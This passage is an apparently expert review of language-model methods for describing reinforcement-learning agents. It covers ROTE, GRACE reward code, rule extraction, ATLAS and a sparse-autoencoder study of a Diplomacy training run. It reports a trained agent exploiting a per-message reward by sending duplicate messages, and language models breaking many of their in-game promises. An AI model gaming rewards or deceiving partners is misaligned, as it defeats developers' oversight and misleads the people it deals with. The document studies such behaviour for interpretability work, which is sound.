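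In a stricter version of ROTE, the language model first lists the agent's internal states and then implements them. For a household agent, it included a "charge" state for when the battery runs low, though the agent had no charging action. The state must have come from general knowledge about robots. Scoring programs against recorded actions cannot filter out such an invention if the program never enters the state, because an unused branch doesn't affect predictions. Someone reading the program would still wrongly conclude that the agent manages its battery.

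### Writing the goal as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) does inverse reinforcement learning by having a language model write a reward function instead of a policy. The reward function is written in Python. It takes a state and returns a number, which should be high for the states an expert brings about and low for others.

The system starts with trajectories from an expert and from an agent that acts at random. A language model reads some of them and writes a first batch of reward functions. GRACE then scores each function $r$ by how well it separates expert states $S_e$ from negative ones $S_n$:

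$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_e}\big[\ln D_r(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_n}\big[\ln(1 - D_r(s))\big], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

$D_r(s)$ acts as an estimate of the probability that the state came from the expert, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy being trained gives to the action. The best possible score is 0. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is 0.2 throughout, a function that returns 3 for expert states and −3 for negative ones scores about −0.23, while one that returns 0 for everything scores about −1.97.

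To improve a function, GRACE gives the language model the function's code, a sample of states that the function scored wrongly and the values it returned for them. The language model rewrites the code, and GRACE scores the new version and keeps the best functions in the pool. In BabyAI, an early function had the wrong number for the colour yellow and did not recognise boxes. By the tenth round, the language model had used these examples to correct both errors. The search took under 100 rounds for a single function covering many BabyAI tasks, and about 2,000 calls to the language model for each task in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with walking and hopping robots.

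Finally, GRACE tests the best reward function by training a new agent on it. If that agent finds a loophole, GRACE can add its trajectories to the negative examples and resume the search. Sapora and colleagues did this ten times in MuJoCo but not in BabyAI, where they considered it unnecessary. The table gives the new agents' success rates on six BabyAI levels. GAIL is an older method that trains a neural network to recognise expert behaviour and uses its output as the reward.

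| Level | True reward | GRACE, 8 expert trajectories | GAIL, 2,000 expert trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Using eight trajectories rather than 2,000 is impressive, but it probably depends a lot on what language models know about keys, doors and BabyAI itself. The team designed three new levels to reduce that advantage, and the results there are much weaker. Even the true reward produced an agent that always failed in SortColors and one that nearly always failed in PlaceBetween, so those two levels provide little evidence about the quality of GRACE's reward functions. Only OpenMatchingDoor, where the agent has to open the door that matches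 the key's colour, allows an informative comparison. GRACE's agent succeeded there less than half as often as the agent trained with the true reward.

The expert trajectories in BabyAI also came from a hand-written program that solves the levels optimally, not from trained agents. Unlike ROTE, GRACE assumes that the demonstrator is good at something, which makes it a risky choice for describing an agent with odd habits.

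### Why several reward functions fit

Classical inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert does at least as well as any other policy. In symbols, it solves

$$\max_r \min_\pi \; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r)$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. If $r$ is zero everywhere, every policy has a total of zero and none beats the expert. A function that rewards nothing therefore passes the basic requirement for any behaviour at all. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which behaviour is best, either.

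Some of this freedom is harmless or even useful. In OpenDoorLoc, GRACE's agent did far better than the one trained on the true reward, which gives reward only on success. GRACE's functions can also give partial credit for progress. One published BabyAI function returns 1/(1 + distance) as the agent approaches its target and 100 when the agent faces it. This differs from the true reward, but someone reading the function would still identify the right goal.

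Other differences matter, such as those in OpenTwoDoors, where GRACE often proposed functions that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. For SortColors, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up both objects and dropping them anywhere. The mistake with the doors can be explained by the set-up. GRACE used only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example, and two open doors look the same whichever one the agent opened first. The negative examples were unlikely to show both doors opened in the wrong order, because a random agent would rarely open both.

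Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant negative trajectory easily fixes such errors. That is true, but someone who can supply a trajectory with the doors in the wrong order already knows that the order matters. Their alternative, which treats everything the newly trained agent does as negative, doesn't require that knowledge, so it is the better option when nobody knows the goal.

### Turning explanations into rules

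*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* converts written explanations of trained agents into rules that can select actions. The language model only translates a question, such as "When will you uptilt?" (about tilting a phone-mast antenna), into a database query. A clustering program and a fixed template produce the answer.

The team gives two reasons for not using a language model to write the explanations. First, it wanted to save computation, since it regards language models as unsuited to numerical data. Second, when it tried DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-32B and Mixtral-8x7B, they left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest. Much stronger models exist now, so these failures are weak evidence about what current models can do, though a template still has the advantage that it cannot omit a condition.

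To build an explanation, the system divides each number in the state into levels such as "low", "medium" and "high". It groups the situations in which the agent took a given action and keeps the conditions that hold in all the common cases of each group. The template joins these conditions with "and" within a group and "or" between groups. Each condition becomes a rule with a weight. If a condition held in 200 recorded steps and the agent pushed right in 180 of them, the rule "push right" gets a weight of 0.9. In a new state, the system picks the action with the highest total weight, and if no rule applies, it uses the nearest condition.

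The team measured fidelity as agreement with the agent's recorded actions, and performance as the reward earned by following the rules in the environment. These are the results for MountainCar, with the reward scaled so that −100 means the car never reached the flag. F1 combines precision and recall.

| Levels per number | Accuracy | F1 | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 87.9% | 60.9% | −69.7 |
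| 5 | 91.6% | 86.9% | −68.8 |
| 6 | 90.5% | 86.2% | −81.7 |
| 7 | 89.0% | 84.5% | −87.5 |

With two levels, the rules matched the agent much less closely by F1 than with five, but they controlled the car almost as well. Going from five levels to six lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point but lowered reward much more. A few wrong actions can be harmless in some situations and serious in others, so the rules' match to the agent and their reward need to be measured separately.

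In the antenna results, rules that matched 80% of the agent's actions earned a total reward of 10.10 per episode, while rules that matched only 70% earned 10.88. The agent itself earned 11.08. Choosing between the two explanations by reward would therefore have favored the less faithful one. The fidelity scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team computed them on the same records it used to derive the explanations.

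### Learning states from categorised steps

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) learns a finite-state model for agents whose actions and observations are free text. Two runs of such an agent rarely contain exactly the same step, so counting repeated steps does not work directly. Instead, a language model reads all the runs and proposes categories for the actions and observations, merges categories that mean the same thing, and then assigns every step to a pair of categories.

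Next, an established algorithm called Alergia arranges the categorised runs in a tree that branches wherever they diverge, then merges branches whose continuations are similar. This produces a labelled Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability on each arrow.

The merging step can reveal memory. Suppose ATLAS received records of an agent in MiniGrid's Unlock. The label "facing the locked door" would usually be followed by wandering off when the agent doesn't have the key, and by opening the door when it does. Because what follows differs, Alergia would keep two states with the same label, and a reader could see that the agent's behavior there depends on something earlier in the episode.

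The chain mixes the agent's choices with the environment's responses. If an arrow has a probability of 30%, the agent may choose that path 30% of the time, or it may always try to take it and succeed 30% of the time. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues point out that a variant of the algorithm could learn a decision model instead, which would help to separate the two. They don't report testing how well the chains predict new runs. Errors in the categories would be particularly hard to notice, because if the language model gives two different tactics the same label, the algorithm's input doesn't distinguish them.

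### Searching for the simplest program that fits

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* searches for programs that describe how 411 people and four language models played rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. The players were not trained by reinforcement learning for the game, but the method would work on any record of choices. The search uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to raise their score. Unlike ROTE's programs, the resulting programs output a probability for each move and have parameters that the system fits to the data.

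The score depends on the probability that the program gives to moves in games it was not fitted to, and on the program's simplicity, which the team estimates from the number of operators and variables in the code. The resulting programs predicted play better than a standard model from behavioural game theory and at least as well as a neural network.

For each group of players, many programs of different complexity fitted almost equally well, so the team picked the simplest one whose score was within 0.005 of the best. The program for people uses three numbers to track only how often the opponent has used each move. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro uses nine numbers to track which move tends to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 uses 27 to look back one move further.

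The programs for the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 predicted each other's players almost as well as their own, with differences of at most 0.017 in average probability, so they are weak evidence that GPT-5.1 reasons about longer patterns than Gemini. The evidence for a difference between people and these models is much stronger. The team calls the programs hypotheses and does not claim that they are the players' true mechanisms. The program for people also describes an average over hundreds of players and might fit few of them individually.

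### Detecting events in raw traces

SySLLM's team wrote its captioners by hand. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, present a system that might replace such captioners by writing small programs that detect events such as "cushion rebound" in the raw numbers of a physics simulation. The simulations are of physics puzzles and pool shots, not trained agents.

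The system scores each detector without events labeled in advance. It checks whether recordings with similar motion get similar detections, adds a bonus for novelty, and subtracts penalties for long or slow code. With 12 detectors per environment, the language model Qwen3.6 35B solved 81% of the pool tasks, up from 46% with images alone. In a study, 100 participants rated summaries based on the detections as more accurate than summaries based on images.

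The score does not test whether a detector finds the event it is named after. A program called "cushion rebound" that responds to any fast ball could still give similar results for similar shots. Memery and Subr warn that a high score does not guarantee a valid detector, and describe one that scored fairly well even though its thresholds were arbitrary and it reported a detection at every time step. They later tune groups of detectors by whether a language model can match summaries to recordings, which should catch some of these errors. Checking detectors against a few hand-labelled events would be an easy extra safeguard when describing an agent, since a misnamed detector would put false statements into every caption that uses it.

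### What each check can catch

| Check | Example of an error it can catch | Example of an error it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run a program on recorded steps | The wrong turn at a wall | An invented battery state that the program never enters |
| Run the program on a new map | A memorised route | A wrong reaction to something absent from both maps |
| Separate expert states from random ones | A reward for something random agents also do | Doors opened in the wrong order |
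| Train a new agent on the reward | A loophole that the new agent exploits | A wrong goal that coincides with the right one in every training level |
| Let extracted rules control the environment | Rules that fail at the task | Rules that succeed by a different method from the agent's |
| Score predictions on new games, with a bonus for simplicity | Code that fits accidents in the data | A different mechanism that predicts equally well |

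The checks on actions are the most useful for describing a strategy, because they compare the description with what the agent being described did. GRACE's BabyAI results measure whether a newly trained agent completes the task, not whether it moves like the demonstrator. Even if the demonstrator always took a long route, GRACE could produce the same reward function as it would for a short route, and the new agent could take the short one.

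### Right actions, wrong goal

Two of ROTE's scripted agents show how a program can predict an agent's actions well and still get its goal wrong. One agent follows the outer wall clockwise. The other visits the four corners in clockwise order and plans its route to avoid coloured blocks, as if touching one carried a penalty. When there are no blocks along the wall, both walk the same loop. A program for following the wall would then predict every action of the second agent, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the corners or the blocks. As with Langosco and colleagues' mouse, more records of the same kind, with no blocks along the wall, would not settle which description is right.

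Reward code can fail in a similar way, even though its purpose is to state a goal. In MuJoCo's Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. GRACE's published function for this task rewards negative values of features 0 and 1 and positive values of feature 5, because the expert's states usually had those signs. New agents trained on GRACE's rewards for Hopper scored 2,143, close to the 2,212 of agents trained on the true reward. Feature 5 is forward speed in the usual layout of Hopper's state, so the function does reward moving forward. But the features are unlabelled, and the other two may only reflect the expert's posture, so a reader could not tell which of the three the expert was pursuing.

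ROTE predicts only actions, but the ROTE team suggests that predicting an agent's internal states and how they change may amount to inferring its beliefs. If a belief is just a disposition to act, two programs that agree in every possible situation attribute the same beliefs to the agent. Twenty recorded steps cover very few situations, though, so the wall-follower and the corner-visitor can produce identical records despite having different dispositions.

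Executable descriptions make such differences easier to find. A computer can generate maps, run the two highest-weighted programs on each, and list the maps where they disagree. In an open 10 × 10 grid, 36 of the 100 squares lie along the wall, so about 74% of maps with three randomly placed blocks would have at least one block along the wall. Recording the agent on a few of the listed maps would soon show which program predicts its behavior better. ROTE's experiments did not include this step, although the system already produces everything needed for it.

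## Finding changes in strategy during a Diplomacy training run

ROTE's scripted agents followed fixed rules, but an agent in training keeps changing. Its developers want to know how it is changing, partly so they can stop a run that is going wrong. They have no known rules to check a description against, and the records are too long for anyone to read. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in two training runs of an agent that plays the board game Diplomacy. They found some real habits, including one that exploited the reward. But when people used the hypotheses to tell early records from late ones, only some helped, and most of those that a language model had written from summaries did not.

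### An agent that negotiates

Diplomacy has seven players, each commanding a European power in the years before the First World War. They compete for cities and provinces marked as supply centres. There are no dice, and units can support each other's attacks, so players need allies. In Full-Press Diplomacy, players exchange messages before each move, but they don't have to keep their promises.

The agent here is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It plays France, moving units, sending messages and writing diary entries through tool calls. Its records are already text, so the describing model needs no captioner. However, much of that text is the agent's own account of its plans, which may be false. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets ordinary language models play the game, and compares four models' promises with their next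 orders. On average, the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. A description based only on an agent's messages could therefore be badly wrong about its moves.

Yan and colleagues analysed 1,800 trajectories, 36 from each of 25 batches in each of two runs. One run kept improving and the other stalled. Each trajectory was roughly 50,000 tokens long, for a total of about 90 million tokens.

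### Hypotheses from summaries

The first method summarises recursively, as SySLLM does, but on a larger scale. A language model condenses each trajectory into a timeline of about 10,000 tokens, with quotes from the agent's messages and diary entries. It then condenses the 36 timelines from each batch into one summary of about 10,000 tokens. Finally, a language model reads the batch summaries and proposes 10 to 20 hypotheses about what increases or decreases over training.

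By then, each batch's 1.8 million tokens of play have shrunk to about 10,000, so counts can easily be lost, as they were in SySLLM's Crafter summaries.

Some of the hypotheses may also be based only loosely on the records. The final prompt includes a sample hypothesis about an "aggressive and defiant diplomatic tone, frequently issuing ultimatums and rejecting demands". One of the resulting hypotheses describes a "defiant, arrogant, or dictatorial tone", "including issuing ultimatums and rejecting demands". The agent may have become more aggressive, but the model could have written most of this hypothesis from the prompt alone. Two other hypotheses, that the agent has less trouble submitting orders and is less often eliminated early, would be reasonable guesses about almost any successful run. Like the SySLLM study, this one has no control in which the model writes without any records.

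### Hypotheses from sparse autoencoders

The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns a language model's internal activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations from the few nonzero numbers. Each position in the list is called a feature and often responds to one recognisable concept, such as mentions of Napoleon.

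Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the two steps as

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activations for one token, $a$ is the list of features, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. In the Diplomacy study, $x$ has 5,376 numbers and $a$ has about 262,000.

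Jiang and colleagues used such features to label text from any source by passing it through a separate "reader" model. Yan and colleagues did the same with Google's Gemma 3 27B as the reader. The features therefore show what Gemma detects in the agent's writing, which is evidence about the agent's behaviour but not about how its network works internally.

The team kept only the text the agent wrote, added up each feature's activations over a trajectory, and correlated the total with the batch number. A language model then read passages in which a feature was active, wrote a label for it and rated how interesting it was. Single features are often too narrow to be useful, so the team added a step called Meta-Autointerp, in which a language model groups related features and writes one hypothesis for each group. One group combined four features, including references to Napoleon, "empire" and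 royal titles. The features for "empire" and royal titles rose sharply at batch 13.

When activations are added up, an agent that writes more will have higher totals for most features. About 60% of the features rose with training, and the reward included a bonus for each message, so longer records could explain part of the increase. To check the Napoleon group, the team counted related keywords and adjusted for the amount of text. The adjusted counts closely followed the activations.

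This method also found ultimatums, formal non-aggression pacts, messages in foreign languages and corrupted text. The summaries led to broader claims, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany. The imperial role-play is good evidence that the method used the records, since no one would predict it from the rules of Diplomacy.

### Tests with language models as judges

Yan and colleagues tested each hypothesis by showing language models two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asking which came later. The models answered with and without the hypothesis. Accuracy improved significantly with 90% of the hypotheses from grouped features, 45% of those from single features and 21% of those from summaries.

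A high score on this test, such as the 90%, shows that the description fits the feature, but not that the behaviour became more common, because of how the team chose the excerpts. If a hypothesis stated that a behaviour increases, the team took the late excerpt from passages where the feature was highly active and picked the early one at random. Suppose imperial titles appear in 2% of excerpts throughout training. The late excerpt would always contain them and the early one almost never would, so a judge who followed the hypothesis would be right 99% of the time.

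The team also ran a version with both excerpts chosen at random. The average gain from feature-based hypotheses fell only from 8.0 to 7.0 percentage points, so the selection does not explain most of the gain. Hypotheses from summaries gained 8.3 points in both versions, so the two methods look much more alike by average gain than by the 90% and 21% figures.

### Two studies with people

In the first user study, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without being told which method produced them. They scored each one 0 or 1 separately for helpfulness and clarity.

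| Source | Helpfulness | Interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 |

These ratings measure whether a developer would want to explore a hypothesis, not whether it is true. The instructions may also have favoured the hypotheses from summaries, because one of them was very close to the instructions' example of a helpful hypothesis, that the agent increasingly "uses strategic deception to mislead opponents about intentions".

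The second study had 32 participants, who gave 277 responses. Each participant read five pairs of excerpts and judged which excerpt in each pair came later in training, then judged the same pairs again with a hypothesis as a hint. Without hints, participants were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. The table shows their accuracy with each of the 18 hypotheses.

| Source | Better than 48% | Worse than 48% |
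| --- | --- | --- |
| Grouped features | Territorial claims 100%, imperial role-play 83%, ultimatums 80%, coalition building 75%, game-theoretic reasoning 71%, military strength 62%, reflection on manipulation 60% | Reciprocal exchange 46%, formal non-aggression pacts 33%, corrupted text 29%, tool errors 25%, foreign languages 20% |
| Summaries | Focus against Germany 89% | Aggression 33%, deception 25%, risk tolerance 22%, fewer early eliminations 20%, less trouble submitting orders 0% |

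Seven of the 12 feature-based hypotheses helped participants, compared with one of the six from summaries. Participants' accuracy averaged 57% with the feature-based hypotheses and 32% with those from summaries. It was 25% with the deception hypothesis, which the developers had nearly endorsed in their instructions.

The scores for individual hypotheses are unreliable. An accuracy of 89% probably means eight right answers out of nine, which guessing would produce about 2% of the time. With 18 hypotheses, one such result would not be surprising. Each hypothesis also had only five pairs of excerpts, so one misleading pair could affect several people's answers. Although the paper describes comparing the same pairs with and without a hint, every published gain is the difference from the overall accuracy of 48%. A hypothesis with easy pairs would therefore look more helpful than it was.

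Even so, the developers' ratings did not predict which hypotheses people could use. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) reports that in decisions about nutrition, people's preferences among explanations also did not reliably predict how well they performed with them. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue for measuring whether an explanation changes what people do, which they call actionability.

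### Why a real change can be hard to use

A behaviour can become much more common and still be nearly useless for identifying a late excerpt. Let $p_E$ be the share of early excerpts that contain it and $p_L$ the share of late ones. Suppose a reader picks the excerpt with the behaviour as the later one, and guesses if both or neither contain it. The reader's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_L - p_E}{2}$$

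If the share of excerpts that mention Napoleon rises from 1% to 5%, a statistical test on thousands of excerpts would easily detect the change. But the reader's accuracy would be only 52%, because most pairs don't mention him. Yan and colleagues found this problem with foreign languages, where several pairs contained no instance of the behaviour.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) recommends reporting separately how often a hypothesis applies and how often it is right when it does. In one test, the hypothesis that a retrained model gives harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of cases. That finding is important, even though it would barely help anyone identify which model gave a random answer.

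Longer records can make the same hypothesis useful. A trajectory of 50,000 tokens contains 200 excerpts. The Napoleon references would appear in about two excerpts of an early trajectory and ten of a late one, so a reader could easily tell the two apart by counting. Testing some hypotheses from summaries also requires whole games. An excerpt of 250 tokens can hardly show whether France survived the first few years, but someone with a table of elimination dates could check in minutes. The second study shows that people could not use these hypotheses on short excerpts, but it does not show that the hypotheses were false.

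The Diplomacy study also does not show that language models write worse hypotheses than sparse autoencoders. Jiang and colleagues found larger differences between sets of text with autoencoders than with language models, at a half to an eighth of the cost. But when Kempf and colleagues improved the language model method, it matched the autoencoder method in accuracy and described behaviour in more abstract terms. Their language model compared the full text of two answers to the same prompt before anything was summarised. The weakness of the Diplomacy study may instead be its heavy compression.

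### Adding the behaviours to a prompt

Yan and colleagues also tested whether their findings could improve play. They added ten behaviours, each with three examples, to the prompt of Qwen3, a language model that had not been trained on the game. Its average score as France rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65.

The paper describes ten games with the additions and ten without, and reports a significant difference (t = 2.91, p = 0.006). Those statistics are consistent with 20 games in each group. With ten per group, the same averages and standard deviations give t ≈ 2.06 and a p-value just above 0.05.

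A bigger question is whether the behaviours caused the improvement. Duffy and colleagues had already shown that a more aggressive prompt can greatly change play without any analysis of a training run. Their prompt discouraged the model from leaving units in place, and a small model playing as France went from winning three games in ten to winning nine in ten. Yan and colleagues' additions also encourage assertive play, and their comparison group was not given other text of similar length.

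The examples in the prompt do not always match their headings. The priority in one diary entry under the heading about bold opening moves is "secure safe moves, avoid early conflict". The team describes all ten behaviours as coming from grouped features, but the last two, a focus against Germany and risk-taking, match hypotheses from summaries. The higher score is therefore weak evidence for any particular hypothesis. A prompt with ten behaviours that became less common during training would have been a good control.

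### A reward exploit and an early warning

The most useful finding came from a feature showing that the agent had started sending duplicate messages. The agent received a reward of 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases, so a developer can remove this bonus or reward only new messages. The team confirmed the duplicates with a simple text search, so the finding does not depend on how anyone interprets the feature.

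While checking the messages, the team noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Yan and colleagues suggest that the habit spread from the rewarded action to a similar one. This is plausible, but the evidence is only that the two behaviours increased together in one run. Training again without the message bonus would test the explanation. If it is right, the duplicate diary entries should disappear too.

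The team also compared the successful run with the one that stalled. The runs' rewards were similar until batch 9, but from batch 6 a classifier using 20 features could tell their trajectories apart with an AUC of at least 0.8. This means it ranked a random trajectory from the successful run above one from the stalled run at least 80% of the time. Most of the signal came from one feature, which tracked correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. The agent learned to use this tool only in the successful run.

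This explains the failure in terms a developer can act on. It is less convincing as an early warning, because the classifier learned from trajectories already labelled by run, and the team knew which run had failed. Any two training runs will differ, often in ways unrelated to success. The useful next step would be to count correct uses of the tool in new runs and see whether low counts predict failure.

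### Other runs and agents without text

The findings about change over training come mainly from one successful run. Its hundreds of trajectories can show convincingly that imperial language increased, but they all come from the same agent at different stages of training. If the team trained another agent from a different random start, it might play equally well and never mention Napoleon. Only repeated runs can show which changes training in Diplomacy tends to produce. The focus against Germany may also be specific to France, which borders Germany.

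More text from the same games may not help if those games never prompt the behaviour in question, as with Langosco and colleagues' mouse. Kempf and colleagues studied a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Neither of their methods detected this assumption from answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts, because it never appeared in the answers.

Much of what the autoencoder method found in Diplomacy concerns wording, such as titles, ultimatums and treaty language. A MiniGrid agent produces no text, and if a captioner described its moves, Gemma's features would respond to the captioner's vocabulary. The overall procedure would still work with other measurements. For example, a developer could use event detectors like Memery and Subr's to count how often the agent fetches the key first, compare the counts across batches, and test any trend on new episodes.

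A developer could also train a sparse autoencoder on the agent's own network. DuPlessie did this with a network trained by reinforcement learning on a simple task, and found some interpretable features but many that never became active. Interpretable features would be a starting point for claims about how the agent works. However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with partly random, frozen components came close to fully trained ones on several standard measures, so a good score on those measures is not enough to show that a feature matches something the agent uses. To test that, a developer would have to change the feature's activation and see whether the agent acts differently, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze-solving mouse.
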